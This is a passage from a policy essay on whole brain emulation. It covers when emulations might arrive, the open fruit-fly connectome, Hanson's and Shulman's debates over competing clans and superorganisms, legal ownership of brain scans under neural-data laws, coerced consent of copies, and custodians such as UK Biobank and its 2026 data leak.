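If computers are the last required technology to be ready, a million dollars will run at most one emulation at first. There will be few copies, and emulations of small animals will probably have given plenty of warning. If scanning or neuroscience is last, computers will have become cheaper in the meantime, so the first owner can make many copies immediately. The most typical of these futures had fewer than a thousand emulations per million dollars, but some had billions. Sandberg does not know how seriously to take such extreme cases.

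Computers were the last technology to be ready in 56 per cent of the simulated futures, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. With a different set of data on computer prices, neuroscience was last in 51 per cent and computers in 32 per cent. Sandberg warns that the results largely reflect his own guesses.

Since then, the order in which the required technologies will arrive has become clearer. A rich company could already rent the computers for one emulation, but nobody has the scanner or the neuron model, so one of those will probably come last. Suppose the first human emulation arrives in the late 2040s, as Schons optimistically guesses, and computing is a hundred times cheaper by then. An emulation would cost $3.5 million a year instead of $350 million, and an owner with $35 billion could run 10,000 copies in the first year, before any competitor had built a plant. An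 earlier arrival would still be more gradual than a later one, but it is probably too late for the most gradual arrival.

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would exist at the start. If hospitals had already scanned 500 people when somebody discovered the missing rules for how neurons work, hosts could start 500 different people instead of 10,000 copies of one. Sandberg's model also suggests this, since he notes that when scanning comes last, a few brains may supply the templates for many emulations.

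Early scanning, however, makes neuroscience the last step, and Sandberg says breakthroughs could then come suddenly, perhaps after the public had stopped paying attention. A more varied first population would therefore mean less warning. Also, with scans costing billions of dollars each, few companies would pay for hundreds that they could not yet run.

### The open map of the male fly

The male fly map that hobbyists connected to video games gives some idea of how fast published brain data can spread. Google Research and the Janelia Research Campus, an American laboratory, announced the finished version on 3 September 2026. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the result of a decade-long partnership. The map has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and anyone can download it.

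Three days later a software engineer, Alex Wormuth, posted a demonstration of a model of the fly's nervous system connected to the video game Doom. According to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026), each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons in the model, and the program turns the resulting activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells, in the hope that the model will learn to avoid damage. The next day another developer, Jessica Paquette, showed a version for Super Mario 64 in which Mario kept flying into a wall. Paquette had used an AI model to write all the code. Both developers published their code, but neither had yet shown that the simulated fly could learn to play.

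HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) offered the data free to researchers worldwide eleven months before the announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* presents the games as an immediate response to the announcement, and they probably appeared in September because that was when programmers outside neuroscience heard about the map. Once those programmers had heard, a regulator who objected would have had a weekend to act, and could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

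Human scans would not spread in the same way, because a human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the fly's and more than a million times as many connections. Hobbyists can run a simple model of the fly, but at first only rich companies and states could afford to run a leaked human template. That protection would weaken, because a thief could keep the template until computers became cheap enough.

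A human template would also raise questions of consent and ownership that the fly project did not. It would hold somebody's memories, and the person, their relatives and the company that paid for the scan could all claim rights over it. The fly project is a good precedent for publishing microscope methods and tracing software, but it offers very little guidance on who should be allowed to download a human template.

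### Hanson's economy of clans

If open methods did produce many owners, those owners would compete. Hanson gives the most detailed account of what might follow. He generally assumes that emulations are cheap to make, markets are competitive and regulation is light.

An employer who can copy workers has no reason to hire the second-best candidate for a job. As long as an emulation earns more than its computer costs, somebody can profit by making another copy, and each extra copy pushes wages down. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to at most about four times the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 people have been scanned and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available. If computing became 10,000 times cheaper than today, an emulation would cost $4 an hour to run and earn at most about $16.

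Ordinary humans could not live on such wages. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says all humans would have to retire, although as a group they would be rich and quickly get richer. They would live on what they owned, and those who owned nothing would depend on others.

Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Their members trust one another more than identical twins do today, so a clan can borrow money, bargain over wages and take part in politics as a unit. It can also buy shares in the firms that employ it.

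Hanson thinks shifting coalitions of clans may dominate politics in firms and cities. No clan has a majority, so each needs allies, and a losing clan can always offer some of the winners a better deal. He expects this instability to make lobbying and policy changes expensive, and he expects emulations to try many ways of limiting it. Giving every emulation one vote would work badly, since a clan could make a million copies before an election. He thinks weighting votes by the speed at which an emulation runs might work better, but somebody would have to monitor the computers closely.

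Unstable coalitions of clans help prevent capture, because a coalition that may lose power next month has a reason to leave its opponents some rights. But this protects only the clans that have something to offer a coalition, and an emulation from an unpopular clan may have nobody to bargain for it.

### Whether 1,000 clans would disperse power

For competition, the sizes of clans matter more than their number. In *The Future of Inequality*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects most emulations to come from a few hundred clans. He thinks that probably no clan, firm, city or nation will hold more than a third of the total for its kind. He argues that even great concentration can leave room for strong competition.

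Hanson discusses two patterns in company size that could also apply to clans, though he does not say exactly how large each clan would be. Across the whole economy, a company's size is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth largest is about a tenth the size of the largest. Within a single product category, a few brands usually have most of the market. Hanson illustrates this with a steeper pattern, equivalent to size falling with the square of the rank. The table applies both patterns to 1,000 clans and compares them with an equal division.

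| Division of wages among 1,000 clans | Largest clan | Ten largest clans | Clans needed for more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.1% | 1% | 501 |
| Proportional to 1/rank | 13% | 39% | 24 |
| Proportional to 1/rank² | 61% | 94% | 1 |

If clans followed the pattern for the whole economy, no single clan could dominate, but 24 of them would earn half of all wages. The last row would exceed Hanson's limit of a third if it described the whole economy. But it may fairly describe single occupations, because he expects a few clans to dominate each one, as a few firms now dominate each type of product.

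One clan's dominance would matter more in some occupations than in others. If a clan did 61 per cent of the world's accounting, customers might pay too much, but if it did the same share of computer administration, its members would hold the passwords at most of the competing hosts. Even if the hosts had hundreds of different owners, most of the people able to start an unlogged copy would be copies of one person. Hanson recognises part of the problem and says emulations would need strong policies against favouritism within clans.

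Hanson also estimates, in Overcoming Bias' *Boost For Being Best*, that the best clan would gain only about 20 minutes of extra leisure a day from being the best, provided the two best clans do not agree on wages. He considers the figure too low for several reasons, but it is still true that a clan with a close competitor cannot demand much more money, however many copies it has. Such a clan could still have a lot of power because of where its members work, and two leading clans would have good reason to agree on wages.

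The division of power would also change. In *Variations*, a later chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the top clans to slowly gain a larger share of jobs and capital.

Large clans might also have less power than their share of the work suggests. Writing for Econlib in 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan reads Hanson as predicting that emulations would dominate humans no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders. Caplan also asks why employers, who could copy anyone, would not mostly copy the most robot-like people. Such workers seem unlikely to challenge whoever owns the computers, so judging how concentrated power is requires counting owners as well as clans. Hanson expects emulation firms to be larger than today's, with higher market shares, and most emulations to live in a few big city-states.

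Hanson also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible than they are now. A ruler could run faster than everyone else and give positions of trust to short-lived copies of themselves. To reassure suspicious citizens, a ruler could use what Hanson calls a safe, a sealed program in which a copy of the ruler and a copy of a citizen examine secret evidence and which outputs only a yes or no. A ruler who controlled the computer could fake the answer, so the safe needs to run on hardware the ruler doesn't control.

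A world of 1,000 clans would be hard for any one clan to capture as a whole. Having many clans offers much less protection within a single firm or city, and an emulated person who cannot leave that city gains little from competition elsewhere.

### Whether competition would produce a single bloc

Shulman thinks competition between emulations would eventually put an end to competition. His argument starts with the advantages of a superorganism, a group of emulations that will accept deletion for the group's sake. People do their best work when they are rested and interested, which is only part of the time. A superorganism can save a member in that state, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman suggests this could multiply output several times.

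Training offers a larger advantage because the gains accumulate. The group can train a million copies in different ways, keep the best, delete the rest, and repeat the process with the survivors. It can also keep the results to itself. An ordinary emulation with valuable training might make so many copies that the price of its work collapsed, but members of a superorganism would limit their copying for the good of the group, so the group wouldn't need patents.

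In a market where wages barely cover the cost of computers, even a small advantage decides who survives. Suppose superorganisms start with 1 per cent of all emulations, and their numbers grow 10 per cent more than everyone else's each time the computers come up for rent. They will be in the majority after 49 rounds, or about four years if each round takes a month.

A country could ban superorganisms, but Shulman expects such a ban to fail because of international competition. If economies double in size every few weeks, a country that allows superorganisms could soon be much richer and better armed than one that does not. Other countries would have to follow its example or risk having its rules imposed on them.

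He illustrates the military side with two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of individuals who care about their own survival. Either could destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. The individuals would not attack, because each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. Retaliation would not deter the superorganisms, because they could replace their losses from saved copies, and the war would be no worse for them than the deletions of an ordinary day.

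Shulman concludes that superorganisms would come to predominate unless some world authority prevented it. He also thinks they could form such an authority more easily than humans could, because they can make trustworthy copies and could agree to joint inspection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a single ruling order of this kind a singleton. He suggests in *What is a Singleton?* that one could form without conquest, for example if all advanced cultures came to accept the same values.

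Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, also on Overcoming Bias. He accepts that cooperation can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that they require shared values. Property rights, contracts and trade already let strangers cooperate. An emulation could agree before being copied that the new copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its computer. People who would accept such terms must be much easier to find than people who would die for a superorganism. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from other clans, and extending those rights to dealings within a clan would take little extra effort.

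Hanson also argues that shared values cost more to maintain as a group grows. Members of a team or firm often share loyalties, but people across a nation do so much less, and people across the world hardly at all. As parts of a large organisation adapt to different work, their values drift apart, and detecting and correcting the drift costs money. Shulman would correct it by returning copies to the same saved state. Hanson objects that the group would then lose much of what the copies had learned, because there may be no way to merge the experience of a thousand specialists into one mind. He thinks Shulman has shown, at most, that emulation organisations would be somewhat larger than today's.

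Hanson's argument about markets is stronger than Shulman's. Shulman gives good reasons to expect emulations that accept deletion to outcompete those that do not, but that argument is as consistent with a hundred rival superorganisms as with one. Much of the advantage also comes from copying and deleting workers, which a contract could allow.

Shulman's position is stronger where no court can enforce Hanson's contracts, as between two hostile states. Even within one state, the courts and police would have to be stronger than the strongest clan, and their staff would probably include emulations from some clan. Hanson's evidence about loyalty also comes from people, who can't be copied or reset. Nobody can yet test whether resets would preserve loyalty without erasing too much learning.

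The war example depends heavily on having only two powers. Suppose there are three of equal strength, each with 100 data centres. One attacks another, destroys it and loses 90 data centres in the retaliation. The attacker now has ten, plus whatever it can salvage, and faces a third power that still has 100. The attack would probably end a superorganism's chance of achieving its aims, which it cares about even if it may not care about its members. Having many armed owners can therefore deter even superorganisms, so long as no owner can destroy all the others at once and the bystanders do not side with the attacker.

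### What competition could erode

Competition could turn out badly even if it never produced a winner. According to Shulman, Bostrom argued in 2004 that unrestrained competition between emulations could largely eliminate happiness, humour and conscious experience from the future. This could happen without anyone wanting it. If a change to the emulation software made workers more productive but also risked insanity or altered their values, owners who refused it would lose business to owners who accepted it.

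Competition could drive out emulations that take time off. Suppose a computer costs $4 an hour, and an emulation runs all day but works for only 12 hours, with the rest for sleep, friends and hobbies. It costs $96 a day, so it must earn $8 for each hour of work. A copy that is started fresh for each task and then deleted costs only $4 for each hour of work. If the wage falls to $6, the emulation with friends and hobbies goes bankrupt.

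Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the general result an evolutionary future, where competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming is the historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people on the same land, and larger groups tended to win fights over territory, so over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer.

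The argument does not show that the outcome would be bad. Assadi leaves that open, and Hanson thinks most emulations would consider their lives good. They would be poor and work long hours, but need not suffer hunger, pain or illness. Bostrom's worst case also assumes that consciousness uses resources and that software can work without it, and nobody knows whether this is true. Nor does competition always determine what societies do. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although this probably makes their economies less competitive. Societies with wages near subsistence might have less freedom to make such choices.

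Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between several powers, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. If the future would be evolutionary without any of them, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that none appears. If each independently had a 50% chance of appearing, that minimum would be one in eight.

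The advantage for defenders is the most attractive of the three for supporters of open emulation, because it would leave many owners in place. It is also close to what Eckersley and Sandberg require, since secure computers are a large part of defence when the population lives on them. A small state or a charity whose computers nobody could seize could let its emulations work four hours a day, however hard other emulations worked. But this would help only emulations whose host could ignore the market. Emulations that rented their own computers would still have to outbid the clans that never took time off.

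## Each person's legal ownership of their own scan

Having many hosts helps an emulated person only if that person can refuse one. The law could provide this power, whoever owned the plants and computers, by giving each person ownership of their own brain scan and forbidding anyone to run it without their permission. Anyone trying to capture emulation needs people to copy, and the hope is that so many would refuse that there would be nobody left to copy.

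### Four rights over a scan

Owning a scan could mean any of four things, and a law that granted one might leave out the rest:

- The right to refuse scanning. Nobody may scan a brain unless its owner agreed while alive.
- The right to veto copying. Nobody may start a new copy from a template without permission, even if the scan itself was lawful.
- The right to stop a running copy, by deleting or pausing it.
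- The right to own what a copy earns.

Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* gives an early list of rights for conscious emulations, including the right to copy or not copy oneself and the right not to be shut down against one's will. The list does not mention earnings.

The original person will usually be dead before anyone can run a copy. Their heirs could then claim the rights to the scan, and so could the copies, who all remember being the original. If a later scanning method leaves the brain intact, a living original will have a claim too. The division of rights in the table is probably the most defensible.

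| Right | Who should hold it after copying | Danger if someone else holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse scanning | The original, until the scan begins | Relatives could sell the brain of somebody who never agreed |
| Veto copying | Each copy, for its own saved states, and the original if still alive | The host or the heirs could start copies at will |
| Stop a copy | The running copy alone | The holder would have the power of life and death |
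| Own the earnings | The copy, perhaps after a small royalty | Heirs would profit from every extra copy |

The veto over further copying is the hardest to assign. Suppose a host starts two copies of a woman called Ana. One wants more copies made and the other objects. A law could require both to agree before anyone uses Ana's original template. But the willing copy also controls the saved states of its own life, and a state saved a minute after waking differs from the original template by only that minute. Anyone with permission to copy that state can, in effect, copy Ana. The law could close this gap by requiring every copy's consent for all further copying, but that would be unworkable for a clan of thousands. In practice, one willing copy could consent for all of them. This would also harm a living original, since each new copy would know the original's passwords and secrets.

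The right to stop a copy needs a matching right not to be stopped, because a host forbidden to delete a copy could still pause it for a century or run it at a thousandth of human speed. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg has asked whether emulations should have a right to run in real time so they can deal with the rest of society.

Earnings from a scan matter less than they seem to if, as Hanson expects, copies earn only a little more than they cost to run. Suppose a copy costs $4 an hour to run and earns $4.40. A 10 per cent royalty to the heirs would take 44 cents, leaving too little to run the copy.

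### What present law covers

No existing law grants these four rights. The nearest precedents concern removed tissue and recordings of brain activity.

The leading American case on removed tissue is *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990). John Moore had leukaemia, and in 1976 doctors at the university's Los Angeles hospital removed his spleen. They used his cells to develop a cell line, which the university patented. The California Supreme Court held that Moore could not sue for the taking of his property, because he had kept no ownership of the cells once they left his body. The court feared that such claims would make innocent researchers liable. But Moore could sue his doctor for failing to tell him about the research and the doctor's financial interest in it.

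If a court treated a scan as the court in Moore's case treated his cells, the person's estate could sue the laboratory for hiding its plans, but could not claim the template or anything the copies earned. The Moore court also regarded the patented cell line as distinct from the cells it came from, and a template is further removed from tissue than a cell line is. A later court could reasonably decide that a record of somebody's memories should be treated differently, since the Moore court did not rule out property in removed cells for every purpose.

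Chile has gone furthest in protecting brain activity. A 2021 constitutional amendment requires the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought a headset from Emotiv, an American company whose headsets record the brain's electrical activity. He found that Emotiv was keeping his recordings on its servers. In 2023 the Supreme Court applied the amendment, ordered Emotiv to delete the recordings and told the authorities to examine the device. heise online's *Consumer protection* reports that the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul has a similar law.

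In the United States, Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counts five state laws on neural data by mid-2026, in Colorado, California, Montana, Connecticut and Vermont. Delaware became the sixth when its governor signed a privacy bill on 2 September 2026, according to the Delaware Governor's Office's *Legislative Advisories #57* (2026). Most of these laws add neural data to a list of sensitive personal information:

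- Californians can ask a company to delete or correct their neural data and can refuse its sale, according to the Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026).
- From January 2027, companies in Delaware will need a person's consent before they process neural data, as Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation* explains.
- Vermont's law is broader. The text in the Vermont Legislature's *H.814* (2026) recognises rights to mental and neural data privacy and to freedom of thought.

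The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5179*, a bill from the same year, comes closer to a right over copying. If a person withdrew consent, companies would have 30 days to delete that person's neural data and tell anyone they had shared it with to do the same. A court would presume damages of at least $10,000 for an unauthorised transfer. That would be a serious penalty for selling a headset recording, but at present prices it would cover only 15 minutes of running one emulation.

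If a legislature extended the deletion rule to templates without changes, an original or an heir could withdraw consent and force a host to erase everything made from a scan. That would kill any running copies, whereas erasing a recording harms nobody. A deletion right for scans should therefore cover stored templates but not running copies.

The nearest thing to a global standard is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, the Recommendation's main provisions are that consent must be free and informed, that people should be able to choose at any time whether to use the technology, and that states should ban direct or indirect pressure to accept neurological enhancement. The Recommendation is not legally binding, though Inside Privacy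 notes that an earlier UNESCO recommendation on AI helped inspire the EU's AI Act.

### Whether a scan of a dead brain is neural data

Lawmakers wrote these rules for headsets and implants, which pick up signals from a living nervous system. A scan of a preserved brain records structure instead, because dead tissue has no activity to measure.

Because of this difference, most of the American laws probably don't cover such scans. California and Colorado define neural data as information generated by measuring the activity of a person's central or peripheral nervous system, and Connecticut's definition covers only central nervous system activity. Montana's also includes "data associated with neural activity", and a lawyer could argue that a map of synapses fits that phrase. Colorado has a second category, biological data, which includes data on the composition of the nervous system, but only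 when somebody uses the data to identify a person. A host that runs a template as a worker already knows whose brain it is, so it doesn't need to use the data that way.

UNESCO's definition is wider and would seem to include a structural scan. A brochure by three of its national commissions describes neural data as revealing the "structure, activity and function of the nervous system". A government that wanted to protect scans could copy that wording. American states may well copy the narrower version, because the Neurorights Foundation recommends the American Medical Association's definition as a model, and that definition also depends on measuring activity.

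A law that protects neural data could cover recordings of a person's brain activity but not the more important file, the template that can run as a person. If a laboratory records a volunteer's brain activity for an afternoon to help set the parameters of a neuron model, and scans the volunteer's brain after death, the recordings are neural data but the template made from the scan probably is not.

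Death is a further obstacle because privacy rights, such as the right to ask a company to delete data, generally belong to living people. The EU's data protection regulation expressly excludes the dead, although member states may make their own rules for them. Body donation law better protects the first of the four rights. In most American states, relatives cannot donate the body of someone who refused while alive to donate it. But a person who agrees to donate their brain for research gains no continuing control over the data researchers extract from it.

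The Observer Research Foundation's *Digitising Consciousness and Cognitive Sovereignty* (2026), unlike most policy papers, discusses emulation directly. It warns of involuntary cloning and recommends that India treat neural data as a special category in privacy law. Its proposals are mostly about securing neural signals, so they too would need to be extended to cover brain structure and people who have died.

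### One willing person is enough

A country could close all these gaps and give everyone a perfect veto over the use of their own scan. That would protect people who did not want to be copied, but it would do much less to stop a company or government from assembling a workforce of emulations.

Adrian Kent (2019) points out in *Replication Ethics* that running N copies of one person takes one scan, while running N different people takes N scans. An owner therefore has a financial reason to copy one person many times, even if that person isn't unusually willing. Hanson writes in *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill every job that used slaves.

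If 95 of a factory's 100 workers strike, the employer has only five left and probably has to negotiate. But if 95 of 100 scanned people refuse to work for a host, it can still run as many copies of the other five as its computers will hold. Even if only one person in a million were willing, a world of eight billion would supply 8,000 people to copy, eight times as many as Hanson thinks it takes to push wages down close to the cost of computers.

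Some of the few people willing to consent would do so out of loyalty to a cause or a ruler, rather than because they were reckless or badly informed. A faction that wanted loyal guards would look for these people. The six officials who copied one of their own group would have had that person's full consent.

Unlike the veto, a limit on the number of copies per person would make a large workforce depend on the consent of many people. With a limit of 1,000, a workforce of a million would need 1,000 consenting people, and some of them might change their minds. Hanson accepts that strong worldwide regulation could hold down the number of copies, but he thinks it would require surveillance that is hard to manage. The limit also works only if someone can prove how many copies are running.

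The veto would be even weaker if the first emulations are the generic kind that Schons expects. A law could let each of perhaps 500 contributors block the whole project, or let none of them block it.

### Whether owners would choose slaves

Who would the willing templates be? Caplan thinks that owners would pick docile people and treat them as slaves. His argument has five steps, which Caplan set out in 2016:

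1. Most humans would not see emulations as human, and their legal systems would follow them.
2. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what situation each copy woke up in. Without moral or legal barriers, they would choose whatever paid best.
3. The only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is uncertainty about what the worker can do, especially if the owner can select for docility.
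4. Copying removes the uncertainty. An owner can start a few dozen copies, threaten them with death, see how much they achieve and then demand the same of all the others.
5. Control would last, because better treatment would cost more as the number of emulations grew, and workers chosen for docility would be unlikely to organise a rebellion.

The fourth step responds to a standard explanation of why slave owners often used rewards as well as punishment, which is that owners who do not know what people can do set quotas badly. Caplan's example, in an exchange on Econlib (2016), is an owner who kills every slave whose output is below the 90th percentile and so loses 90 per cent of them. An owner of copies would know the right quota. Caplan does not think emulations would be conscious, so he sees no cruelty in this and considers it a great outcome for humans. Anyone less certain that emulations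 would lack consciousness can accept the five steps and draw the opposite conclusion.

Hanson's main economic answer is that slavery pays only when a free worker would earn much more than a slave costs to keep. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, on Overcoming Bias, he supposes that if an emulation cost $10 a year to run and earned $100, many people would be tempted to copy emulations secretly and force them to work. If competition pushes the wage down to near $10, the temptation mostly disappears. In the summary of *The Age of Em*, Hanson says low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves. When McCluskey asked in a review how far above subsistence wages would be, Hanson guessed 10 per cent would be typical.

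This answer is sound for the economy Hanson describes, but it does not cover the years before then. With computing a hundred times cheaper than now, an owner who paid the emulation nothing could keep about $120 of the $200 that an hour of senior professional work costs, until there were enough copies to push the price down. Few companies would have a scanning plant in those years, so competition would be weakest during the period when slavery was most profitable.

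An owner with many slaves could also make a large profit from a small margin on each. If a slave costs $4 an hour to run and the wage for its work is 10 per cent higher, the owner gains 40 cents an hour. A million slaves working around the clock would bring in about $3.5 billion a year. A ruler who wants slaves as obedient police does not need to make a profit on them.

Hanson also argues that slavery makes people worse at complicated work. Threats work best for simple tasks that are easy to watch, such as picking cotton, while jobs that need judgement or initiative call for other motives. He sees little reason to select for docility, because although submissive people tend to be more agreeable, which helps in most jobs, they also tend to be more neurotic, which does not. Caplan replies that Soviet nuclear scientists worked quickly and well even though they could not leave and feared for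 their lives. In a later Econlib post, he adds that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners need not spend anything on frightening them.

The historical evidence does not clearly support either of them. Hanson puts slaves at about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) objected that some statements in this survey were wrong and others open to dispute. The figure for the South is certainly too low, since the 1860 census counted nearly four million slaves in the slave states, about a third of their population. The Soviet scientists are a single example, and they had motives besides fear, including patriotism and privileges.

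Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that because scanning destroys the brain, the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. He imagines successful volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. But the volunteers' expectations do not control what a later owner does with their scans, and Hanson says he cannot offer much assurance that attitudes to slavery will stay the same.

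### How closely an owner could watch

McCluskey raised a different objection in a comment on Caplan's five steps, arguing that an owner knows a worker's true ability only if tasks stay much the same, and that fast emulations would change a great deal between inspections. If a human owner checked once a day, ordinary emulated workers would go three or four of their own years between visits, and top managers would go something like millennia. A firm that limited its emulated managers' discretion enough for a human to control it would lose to firms that gave their managers more.

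The objection depends on how fast the workers run. McCluskey's three or four years imply workers running more than a thousand times faster than humans. At five times human speed, a daily inspection would come once every five days of the worker's life, which is closer supervision than many employees have now.

An owner could also appoint emulations as overseers and run them at any speed. McCluskey expects emulated managers to sympathise with emulated workers, but Caplan notes that plantation owners chose overseers who lacked sympathy, and a host could look for a template who lacks it too. The difficulty of monitoring would therefore be a real obstacle to slavery in Hanson's fast economy, but a weak one in the first decades of emulation.

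Caplan is probably wrong that most emulations would have little human personality, since an owner who wanted robots could use AI. But owners' ability to select, test and confine the people they run is enough for capture. Giving people legal ownership of their own scans does not prevent owners from selecting docile people, because those people may well have agreed to the use of their scans.

### Consent under pressure and consent for ever

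Many of the first volunteers for scanning will probably be dying. A company could offer a patient free preservation, a chance of living again and $500,000 for their children, in return for an unlimited licence to copy them. Many reasonable people would accept. Few would read the terms closely, and current practice in neurotechnology gives no reason to expect generous ones. *Tech oligarchs on the brain*, a January 2026 editorial in Norway's main medical journal, cites an American survey in which 29 of 30 neurotechnology companies set no limits on the type or amount of neural data they could collect.

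An emulation's consent is easier to manufacture than a biological person's. A host can ask a copy to agree to further copying and, if it refuses, return it to its saved state and ask again in different words or when it is more tired. If the copy would agree one time in a hundred, a host that asks 300 times has about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one yes, and the copy that agrees will remember being asked only once. A signature or recording of that agreement would look genuine. An emulation's consent should count only if someone outside the host can see every attempt to obtain it.

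Irrevocable contracts are also a problem because copying a person multiplies them. If a person owes $1 million and a host makes 1,000 copies of them, the lender could claim $1 million from each copy, for a total of $1 billion. The law could divide the debt so that each copy owes $1,000, but then a debtor could avoid paying by making copies and deleting most of them. The most workable rule would probably attach the debt to one named copy and let the others start without it.

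Hanson expects debt to replace slavery. He treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights, all of which a slave owner holds. A lender holds mainly a claim on income, and the debtor can usually choose a job and a place to live. Hanson has little objection to such terms when people choose them freely. But a debtor who runs on the lender's computer cannot move out. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argues that an emulation is a slave, whatever its legal status, if the owner of its hardware can delete it for not working.

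One response is to make the rights inalienable, which means that the holder cannot sell them or sign them away. Human law already does this with some rights. Citizens cannot sell their votes, and American courts will not normally order an employee to keep working, though they may award the employer damages. The four rights need different treatment:

- People must be able to waive the right to refuse scanning, or nobody could lawfully become an emulation. They should be able to change their minds until the laboratory starts.
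- Permission to copy should cover a stated number of copies for a stated time, and the person should be able to withdraw it for copies that do not yet exist. Nobody should be able to sell the veto itself.
- No contract should transfer a copy's power to end its own life, or to refuse to have others end it.
- A copy could sell part of its income, within a limit that leaves enough to pay for its computer.

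The third rule would be expensive because much of the saving in Hanson's economy comes from copies that agree in advance to end after one short task. If a copy could change its mind after the task, somebody would have to pay to run it indefinitely, at about $350 million a year in today's prices. Pausing it and storing the file would instead cost roughly $500,000 a year at present cloud rates, or less if the host stored only the differences from the template. Hosts would then start fewer copies, so some people who would have been glad to live for an afternoon would never exist.

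Supporters of free contract would call inalienability paternalistic, and it is for a person who wants a thousand short lives. The better defence is that it protects everyone else. If one person consents to unlimited use of their scan, an owner can gain a million loyal workers, and everybody who refused can lose their bargaining power. The ban on selling votes has a similar justification, because a sale may suit both parties and still give the buyer power at other people's expense.

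### An enforcer outside the host

When Girardi objected to what Emotiv was doing, he could take off the headset and go to court. An emulation can't leave or sue unless its host allows it. The host controls what it sees and whether its messages reach anyone outside. If it complains, the host can restore it to a state saved before it had anything to complain about. If the host started it secretly, no lawyer or relative knows it exists.

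A copy's rights therefore offer little protection unless an outsider can enforce them without waiting for a complaint. That outsider would need access to the host's computers, a way to talk to copies that the host could not block or overhear, legal standing to sue on their behalf, and somewhere else to run them if the host broke the law. Current neural data laws provide much less than this. According to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026), most of the bills that American states considered in 2026 rely on the state attorney general for enforcement, while a few would let individuals sue. An emulation could not use that right unless a court recognised it as a person, which no court has yet done.

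An emulation's speed would hamper the enforcer as much as it hampers McCluskey's owner. If an inspector visited once a month, a copy running at five times human speed would live through five months alone with its host between visits. At a thousand times human speed, it would live through more than 80 years. The inspector would have to be an emulation too, or at least have a permanent presence on the machine.

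The right enforcer also depends on who the captor is. An attorney general with these powers could protect copies from a company. But if the interior ministry runs the computers, the attorney general works for the same government, so the copies need a protector whom that government cannot dismiss.

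## Independent custodians for brain scan data

Copies need a protector, and a custodian could be one. A separate body, rather than the host or the scanned person's heirs, would hold the template for others under duties it could not waive for its own benefit. It would decide who may use the template and sue any host that broke the terms. Nobody has set up a custodian for brain scans, so the evidence comes from organisations that hold other people's blood, DNA and medical records.

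### Who controls UK Biobank

Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank recruited 500,000 British volunteers, who gave samples, answered questions about their lives and let it follow their medical records. It is a charity and a company limited by guarantee, so it has members instead of shareholders and cannot pay them profits. It owns the samples and the database.

UK Biobank's two members are the Medical Research Council, which distributes public money, and Wellcome, a charitable foundation. UK Biobank's *Our Board* explains that the trustees answer to these members, and English company law lets members dismiss a company's directors. Five funders have representatives on the board. The volunteers do not elect any of the trustees, but they have an advisory group, which UK Biobank says plays a central role in making their views known.

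The volunteers gave broad consent for any approved researcher, British or foreign, academic or commercial, to use their data for health-related research in the public interest. Volunteers do not choose between projects, but they can withdraw at any time and have their data and samples destroyed. The charity's legal objects, set out in the Charity Commission's *Governing document UK BIOBANK LIMITED*, also confine it to advancing health and knowledge. The members have amended the governing document twice, though English law requires the regulator's consent before a charity changes its objects.

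A research institution that wants access must show a record of health research and describe its project. Staff check the applicants, outside ethicists review the application, and the board's Access Committee decides on contentious projects and on samples that could run out. The institution then signs a three-year contract that it cannot negotiate. It promises to publish its findings, not to pass the data on, and to delete the data when the contract ends.

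### How the data got out

From 2012, approved researchers downloaded UK Biobank's data to their own computers. UK Biobank opened an online platform in 2021 and in 2024 required nearly all researchers to work on it. They could still download their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained volunteers' records.

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that somebody was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. In June UK Biobank (2026) published an investigation by an oversight committee of its board. The committee described three listings that offered volunteers' records without names or addresses, and connected the listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. The hospitals said that in two cases someone outside the project had used a colleague's login. UK Biobank believes that the people responsible altered the data before exporting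 it, and that nobody bought it. Its monitoring had missed all three listings.

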